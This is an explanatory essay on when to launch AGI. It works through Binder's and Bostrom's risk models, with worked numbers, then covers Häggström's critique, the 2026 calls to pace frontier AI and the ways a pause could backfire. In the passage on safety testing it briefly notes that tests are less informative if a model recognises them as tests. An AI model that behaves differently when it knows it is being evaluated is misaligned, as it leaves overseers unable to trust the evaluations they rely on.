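Waiting to launch AGI exposes the world for longer to state risks, such as pandemics and wars, but developers can often use the time to reduce the step risk, which is the risk from the launch itself. Binder (2021) describes this trade-off in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, using a distinction from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

Let b be the background risk per year, h the residual risk per year after a successful launch, and p the transition risk if developers launch now. Binder's model leaves out residual risk, but it is easy to add. Waiting improves the chance of survival over the long run as long as

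yearly fall in p > (b − h) × (1 − p).

The left side is the benefit of another year's preparation, and the right side is the loss from spending that year under background risk instead of residual risk. The factor (1 − p) is there because waiting delays the lower risk only in cases where the launch would have succeeded.

Suppose the background risk is 0.1% a year, which is close to what Ord's estimates imply, and AGI would end all existential risk. Suppose also that the transition risk starts at 10% and shrinks at a continuous rate of 10% a year. Total existential risk is then lowest if AGI is delayed for about 23 years, until the transition risk has fallen to about 1%.

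| Years before launch | Transition risk at launch | Chance of surviving both the wait and the launch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 90.0% |
| 10 | 3.7% | 95.4% |
| 23 | 1.0% | 96.7% |
| 50 | 0.07% | 95.1% |
| 100 | Practically none | 90.5% |

Most of the benefit of waiting comes in the first ten years, and with these numbers, waiting a century is still slightly better than launching at once.

If the background risk were only 0.01% a year, the best wait would double to 46 years. Faster safety research could either lengthen or shorten the wait. If the transition risk shrank by 50% a year instead of 10%, the best wait would be only about eight years. If it shrank by 1% a year, the best wait would also be short, at about ten years, because each further year would reduce the risk so little.

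Residual risk weakens the case for hurrying. If AGI only halved the yearly risk, from 0.1% to 0.05%, the best wait would rise from 23 to 30 years. If the residual risk were at least as high as the background risk, waiting would never reduce humanity's chance of survival, as long as it did not make the transition more dangerous. Anyone who wants AGI soon to escape other existential risks must therefore believe that it will lower them.

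The rule can also mislead because it accounts for only the next year. Suppose the transition risk will stay at 50% for 30 years and then drop to 5% after a breakthrough in alignment. Following the rule would mean launching today, since the risk will be no lower next year. But that gives a 50% chance of survival, compared with 92% for waiting until the breakthrough.

### Why rivals launch too early

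Governments and companies may care more about their own survival than humanity's. A government that fears a nuclear attack or a revolution could face a 1% chance of destruction every year. In the same calculation, it would wait only about one year and launch AGI at a transition risk of 9%, although humanity would do better to wait until the risk fell to 1%.

Binder points out that publishing a safety technique could therefore increase existential risk. This government might have a system with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, while a more careful project needs 20 years to build one with a 1% chance. The government is slightly better off waiting, which gives it an 81% chance of surviving. If someone then publishes a technique that reduces the risk from the government's system to 9%, the government launches immediately, and humanity's chance of survival falls from 97% to 91%. The technique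 would have been useful if the government had been about to launch anyway.

This danger comes from rivalry, so an agreement about when to launch could remove it. Without one, the launch date depends more on the reckless party's decision than on what is best for humanity.

### Bostrom's case for people alive today

Bostrom arrives at much shorter waits because he asks what would be best for people already alive. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence might cure ageing and most diseases.

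If people now have 40 years left on average, and rejuvenated people could expect 1,400, launching superintelligence immediately increases life expectancy unless the chance that it kills everyone is above 97%. This limit depends heavily on how much the resulting medicine extends life. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 to 60 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

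Bostrom then allows the transition risk to fall over time. His formula has the same form as Binder's, but the danger of waiting is each person's chance of dying, which he puts at 2.5% a year, rather than humanity's chance of going extinct. The table compares the two goals, again assuming that the transition risk shrinks by 10% a year.

| Transition risk at the start | Best wait for humanity's survival | Best wait for the life expectancy of people now alive |
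|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23 years | None |
| 50% | 39 years | 9 years |
| 95% | 46 years | 16 years |

The results also depend on people's circumstances and preferences. Old and sick people have more reason to want an early launch than young and healthy people. People who are unwilling to risk the years they have left for a chance of many more should wait longer. Curing ageing without AGI could also justify a longer wait, because most people would then live to see the launch.

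Bostrom doubts that safety improves at a steady rate. Before AGI exists, researchers can only study weaker systems and guess what will carry over. Once they have AGI, they can test it in a restricted environment and use it to help with the research. He expects a burst of progress over the first weeks or months, good progress for perhaps another year, and then diminishing returns. He therefore recommends an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly until AGI is possible, then pausing for a few months or years before using it widely.

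He also models tests that developers run as the system gets safer. The best plan is then to launch soon if the system keeps passing and keep working on it if it fails, rather than fix a launch date in advance. This works only if the people in charge are willing to delay the launch after a bad result. The tests also have to be informative, which is harder if a model recognises them as tests.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls Bostrom's policy reckless. He objects that Bostrom, whose earlier work stressed the enormous number of people who might live in the future, now leaves them out. Häggström cares about future generations, and he thinks most people would refuse even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. He also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström would require a solid majority of the world's population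 to agree before anyone built superintelligence.

Bostrom acknowledges the narrow focus. In a note introducing the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he writes that he had planned to analyse which timing would minimise existential risk, but set this aside for future work that "might never get done". He apparently also wrote, in the LessWrong discussion, that he would not argue that considering only existing people is the correct approach. His short waits are therefore no evidence that hurrying makes humanity safer. They show that a policy can raise the life expectancy of people alive now while lowering humanity's chance of survival.

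Requiring public consent would stop a few executives from deciding for everyone when AGI should come. But it would not settle the date either, because young people may vote for a delay that many of their grandparents will not survive, and future generations cannot vote.

### Calls to pace AI in 2026

The models assume that someone can simply choose to delay AGI. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September, Amodei called for a slowdown, with support from Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk. Earlier that year, Häggström had criticised Amodei for insisting that pushing ahead with AI was the only option.

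In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the leading companies, and let the government block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

At a background existential risk of 0.1% a year, a 90-day wait adds only about 0.025%, so it is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of an AI catastrophe by more than one in 4,000. The potential harm is greater by Bostrom's standard, since about 15 million people die in 90 days. But the delay causes those deaths only if the next model would have led to cures in time to prevent them, and new medicines usually need long trials.

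A company that waited alone could lose most of its lead, since the best open-weight model is about three months behind the best public closed ones. Laws that bind every American company would solve part of this problem, but companies elsewhere could still catch up.

The proposals have critics on both sides. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes rules for its own benefit. The Next Web reported in October that safety advocates had already complained that an AI bill Anthropic was circulating in Congress was weaker than the main one under discussion. Rules could favour Anthropic over smaller rivals and still reduce risk, so Sacks's charge is mainly a reason to have someone else write them. The safety advocates' complaint is more serious if the transition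 risk is high, because waiting 90 days achieves little when researchers need years.

Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. A pause that comes too early may seem pointless and make people unwilling to pause again when it matters. Development could move to less careful countries, or to military projects if the rules exempt them. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI might advance suddenly when it ended. Governments might also build a powerful surveillance system to enforce the rules, or keep extending a temporary ban until it became permanent.

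These dangers are greatest for a long global ban and smallest when a leading developer uses its own lead for extra testing. As a middle option, Bostrom suggests that the United States and China could suspend large training runs for a fixed period if neither was ahead when dangerous systems were close. Inspectors could check that the biggest data centres were idle. Neither country would have to give up its position, and each could resume if the other cheated.
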